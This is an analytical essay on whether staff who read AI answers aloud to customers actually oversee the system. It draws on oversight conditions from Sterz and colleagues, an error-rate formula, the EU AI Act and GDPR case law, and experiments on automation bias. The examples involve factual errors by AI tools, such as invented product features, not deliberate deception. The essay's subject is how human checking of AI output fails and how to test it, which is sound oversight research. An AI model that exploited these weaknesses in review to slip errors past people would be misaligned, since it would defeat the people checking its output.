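Owen's employer could truthfully tell customers that a person, not its AI, delivers every answer. Companies and governments often defend AI systems this way, arguing that a person stands between the system's output and its effect and can catch its mistakes.

Verbatim relay shows that a person can be in the loop and check nothing. The AI's claim about the heater could reach the customer only through Owen, and he repeated it a moment after it appeared on his screen. Even if the customer had known Owen's exact place in the process, they would not have known whether anyone had checked the answer.

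Defenders of the argument could reply that they meant only someone able to notice a mistake and willing to act on it. That is a much better claim, but an organisation has to show that its staff meet both conditions.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if she has:

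- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on what could go wrong.

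Owen has causal power because he can choose not to say the sentence. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but they count an unattractive option as real. By that standard, even call-centre staff who lose pay for departing from the text on the screen have causal power. But keeping quiet only prevents a false answer, and Owen can't give the customer a true one unless he knows it.

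Most relayers lack epistemic access. Owen could read the sentence about the switch but didn't know whether the heater had one, and Marta didn't know how a hospital payroll works. People often turn to these tools because they don't know the answer, which also makes them bad at checking it. An experienced support worker or a doctor is better able to check.

Self-control requires attention, and a relayer has to listen, read and talk at nearly the same time. Sterz and colleagues accept that a person can exercise self-control in a split second, for example by hitting a stop button when a factory robot is about to injure someone. That works because the danger is visible, whereas on Owen's screen a false sentence about a heater looked just like a true one.

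Relayers' intentions are often a poor fit for oversight too. Marta wanted the job, and an impressive answer helped her whether or not it would work for a payroll. Owen wanted to make a sale. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict that arises when the person overseeing a system also uses its advice in her own work. Nearly every relayer has this conflict, because she would have to be suspicious of the tool while relying on it. An employer makes the conflict worse by scoring staff on how closely they follow the screen.

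A shortage of time can undermine the four conditions, though time isn't one of them. Sterz and colleagues say that a person with only seconds to react may not learn what she needs to know, and in extreme cases may lose the chance to intervene. A salesperson who has to reply within three seconds can't check the answer against the company's manual, even if it is open on her desk. But the lawyer's long pauses in *Huffman* showed that more time doesn't guarantee checking.

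### How much a reviewer changes the error rate

Suppose an AI gives wrong answers at a rate *e*. The person relaying them corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, but also spoils a share *s* of the right ones, by misreading them or replacing them with something false. The listener then hears wrong answers at this rate:

**final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s**

The first term counts the AI's errors that get past the person, and the second counts the errors she adds.

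Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a worker corrects 20% of its errors but makes 1% of its correct answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the AI gets 50 wrong, and the worker corrects 10 of them, leaving 40. She also introduces errors into 9.5 of the 950 correct answers, on average. Customers therefore hear 49.5 wrong answers, an error rate of 4.95%.

A verbatim relayer doesn't correct or spoil any answers, so *c* and *s* are both zero and the error rate stays at 5%. The worker who made an effort saved customers from one wrong answer in every 2,000.

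The result depends heavily on how good the AI already is.

| AI's error rate | Verbatim relay | Worker corrects 20% and spoils 1% | Worker corrects 80% and spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.95% | 1.95% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.79% | 1.19% |

When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even a worker who corrects four-fifths of its errors can make the service slightly worse if she also spoils a small share of its correct answers, because she sees 99 of those for each wrong one. She helps only if *ec* is greater than *(1 − e)s*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors she corrects, and *s* is the share of correct answers she spoils. As an AI improves, its reviewers must become more careful about overruling it or they will do more harm than good.

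The formula counts all errors equally, though some are worse than others. A worker who stops the claim about the heater's switch but gets the colour of two other heaters wrong has raised the total number of errors, yet may have prevented a fire. The formula also leaves out replies that are neither right nor wrong. Owen would have served his customer best by saying he didn't know and would ring her back, and the only drawbacks would have been a delay and perhaps a lost sale.

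### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The current text of *Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, but requires only that people be able to "remain aware" of it.

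In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

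Most live relay will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Owen's tool answers questions about heaters, and Marta's helps her through an interview without evaluating her. The article is still a useful standard, but it has two large gaps. Sterz and colleagues point out that it barely addresses the overseer's intentions. Its list of what an overseer must be able to do also leaves out having enough time. The article's strictest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

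Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to.

Regulators can still treat a decision as "solely" automated under Article 22 when a person relays it. Suppose software rejects a loan application and a bank clerk reads the rejection to the applicant over the phone. If reading it out made the decision partly human, any company could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to read out its software's decisions. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner says the article can still apply to a decision that a human has "rubber-stamped", and European data protection authorities have required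 human involvement to be more than a "token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and the broad method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the companies it supplied with information made the actual decisions.

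The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, while the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Live relay can create the same gap. A clerk who reads out an AI's rejection can't explain it, and the vendor can say the clerk made the decision.

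The ruling doesn't turn every relayed sentence into an automated decision. Owen's answer about the heater decided nothing about his customer's rights. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the court also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Someone would have to show that the clerk follows the AI about as consistently. Even then, her frequent agreement wouldn't settle whether she reviewed anything, since a careful clerk would also nearly always agree with an AI that was nearly always right.

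### How often people catch wrong answers

Laws that call for human oversight assume people can provide it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guides and other policy documents that made this assumption and found little evidence to support it. In the research he reviewed, people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

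Green concluded that requiring human oversight could do harm, because it would let a government defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it. That person would then take the blame, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. He mentioned a counterexample in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His review predates ChatGPT and mostly covers risk scores and computer matches, which are easier to distrust than fluent text.

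*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's wrong answers. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and more than doubled people's confidence.

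The last of these experiments resembles live relay most, because the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. When people gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, those shown the AI's answer declined 7% of the time, and the proportion they got right rose from 7% to 14%. The questions were about film trivia, which matters less than fire safety, and nobody was waiting on the phone. But the result is still worrying for Owen's customer, who needed him to say that he didn't know.

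In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether a chatbot's answers to reasoning problems were right. In three experiments with 1,372 people, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. People deferred to the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or were less inclined to think hard. Marcoccia and colleagues, summarising these experiments, note that neither rewards nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Haste is therefore not the only cause of over-reliance, and giving relayers more time may not prevent it.

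Experienced professionals are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system before the main part of the test, where the suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms.

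Forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect experts from bad AI advice either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's advice. They switched sides to agree with it in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to push the experts' estimates further from the truth.

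### A trial with live prompts

Doctors in one recent experiment received AI suggestions during a spoken conversation, as relayers do. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an assistant followed the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could ignore it. At the end of each consultation they submitted up to three diagnoses.

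After statistical adjustment, the doctors' lists included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The research team has ties to the company that makes the assistant, but the three doctors who marked the diagnoses didn't know which consultations had used it.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 aided consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). The assistant didn't necessarily cause all 29 mistakes. It also ran unseen during the unaided consultations, where its main suggestion was wrong 47 times, and the doctors made the same mistake on their own in 19 of those (40%). The difference between the two rates could be chance in a study this small.

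The published counts also give a rough idea of what the doctors added to the AI. If a doctor's first diagnosis was right whenever it matched a correct suggestion, the aided doctors corrected 6 of the 51 wrong suggestions, so *c* was about 12%. They departed from 16 of the 89 correct ones, so *s* was about 18%. Their first diagnosis was wrong in 61 consultations, compared with 51 for the assistant's suggestion. On the same assumption, doctors who couldn't see the suggestion were right in 14 of the 47 cases where it was wrong, or about 30%. Seeing a wrong suggestion may therefore have kept some doctors from a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

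The numbers are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the aided doctors and the assistant alone. But the trial gives good evidence that the AI improved the doctors' work and no evidence that the doctors improved the AI's. An organisation whose staff perform better with an AI tool may still have ineffective oversight of it.

Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software could barely do better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors had apparently not just adopted its output, though the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

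### What helps people disagree with an AI

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance, though the pathology experiment shows that some remains. For simple questions, a sales tool could have the worker press "yes", "no" or "don't know" before it displays anything. Pressing "don't know" would at least have reminded Owen that he had no independent reason to believe the answer. This would be much harder with open questions, and people tend to dislike systems that make them think first.

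Explanations are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A paragraph about why heaters need safety switches would probably have made Owen more confident. The line from the product sheet listing the heater's safety features would have taken him a second to read and shown that the switch wasn't there.

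People are also less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In a support chat like Alibaba's, a designer could make "I'll check and get back to you" as easy to send as the AI's suggestion. On the phone, an employer can similarly let staff end a call with a promise to ring back, without counting the call as a failure.

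Sterz and colleagues suggest training people on examples of a system's mistakes. Such training might have taught Owen that the tool tends to invent product features. They also describe systems that offer several possible answers when uncertain, which has improved people's accuracy in some tasks. This approach seems better suited to a doctor with five minutes than to a salesperson who has time to read one sentence.

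### The case for deferring to the AI

If an AI is more accurate than the person relaying its words, the person may serve the listener best by repeating them. Suppose an AI answers 99% of product questions correctly and a salesperson alone would answer 90% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will be right in only about one in twelve of their disagreements. Customers would be worse off if she had to follow her own judgement whenever she disagreed.

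*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to the model may have gained so little because they didn't defer to it enough. Models have improved a great deal since then.

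Green would add that if an algorithm is so poor that people must constantly overrule it, it should be improved or abandoned. On that view, regulators who count overrides as a sign of safety are encouraging reliance on human correction, which is a bad substitute for a good system.

The argument is strong, but it depends on evidence that the AI is more accurate at the particular task. Average accuracy can hide large differences between cases. In an exploratory analysis of the trial with Spanish doctors, the assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by about 8 in the easiest, so deferring to it on a case the doctor already understood would have been a mistake.

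The person may also have information the AI lacks. The Spanish assistant processed only the conversation, whereas a doctor in a real surgery can see that a patient is sweating or holding her side. If Owen had had one of the heaters on his desk and seen that it had no switch, he would have had good reason to overrule an AI that was right 99% of the time. A sensible rule would be for staff to defer to the AI by default and speak up when they have specific information that contradicts its answer.

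Occasional corrections can also be worth more than the formula suggests, because an AI may give hundreds of customers the same false answer. If one salesperson notices that the heater has no switch and the company removes the false claim from the tool, later customers won't hear it either. This works only if the company gives staff a quick way to report errors and acts on the reports.

A human can contribute things other than accuracy. A doctor can explain that an AI recommends one treatment, describe the alternative and ask which the patient prefers, so that the patient consents to her treatment. A patient who drives for a living may have good reason to refuse the most effective drug if it makes her drowsy. People also want someone to be accountable for the result, and to explain it in person if it goes badly.

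Consent, context and accountability are good reasons to keep a person in the conversation, but they don't amount to checking the AI's answers. A doctor can sensitively obtain consent for the wrong treatment. A company can compensate a customer for a wrong answer even if no employee read it to them, as Air Canada had to do when its chatbot made a mistake. An organisation that employs people for these reasons should say so, and not claim that they catch the AI's mistakes.

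### Evidence for a claim of oversight

Green proposed that before government agencies use an algorithm, they should have to produce evidence that people can oversee it and submit that evidence for public approval. A company that tells customers, regulators or a court that its staff oversee an AI should meet a similar standard. It should be able to produce figures on review time, overrides and planted errors, and show that its staff are free to disagree.

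The company should measure the time between a suggestion appearing and the worker starting to say it, and compare that with the time needed to check it. If checking the source takes 25 seconds and most staff start speaking after two, they aren't checking. An average can hide this, because a few long pauses can offset many short ones. The company should therefore report the share of answers that staff gave too quickly to have checked, with separate figures for answers about safety, money and health.

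Override rates show how often staff change the AI's answers, but not whether they were right to. Suppose two workers use a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. One corrects 20% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct answers, so she changes about 2% of all answers, and customers get wrong answers 4.95% of the time. The other has almost the same override rate but picks the 2% he changes at random. Even if he fixes every wrong answer he changes, he spoils 2% of the correct ones, and the error rate rises to at least 6.8%. An override rate of zero over thousands of answers is more informative, since it means staff corrected none of the AI's errors, however few there were.

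Planting errors is the most direct test. The company inserts wrong answers into the tool's output without telling staff which ones are wrong, then counts how many the staff catch. It should do this in practice calls with actors, because a false claim about a heater would endanger a real customer. The practice calls need the same time limits and distractions as real ones. Most of the answers should be correct, because frequent errors would make staff unusually suspicious.

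The test needs a large sample. If staff catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *c* is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%. The company must also count how often staff spoil correct answers, which takes an even larger sample because a small rate can cancel the benefit. Even if staff spoil none of 300 correct answers, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which was enough to cancel nearly all of the gain in the worked example.

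Freedom to disagree is harder to measure. The company should compare the pay and scores of staff who depart from the screen with those of staff who follow it. It should also check what paperwork an override requires, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they can't easily explain their doubts. Asking staff to justify a random sample of answers, both accepted and changed, would remove that bias.

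Having a real choice may also affect how people see their own part in an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Staff also have little reason to look for errors if they expect their doubts to change nothing.

If staff fail these tests, the company can move the checking to a time when someone can do it. An engineer could approve the tool's answers about fire safety before any customer calls, and the tool could show only those answers when a customer asked about fire safety. Owen would still read from the screen without checking, but someone who knew the heater would already have checked the answer.
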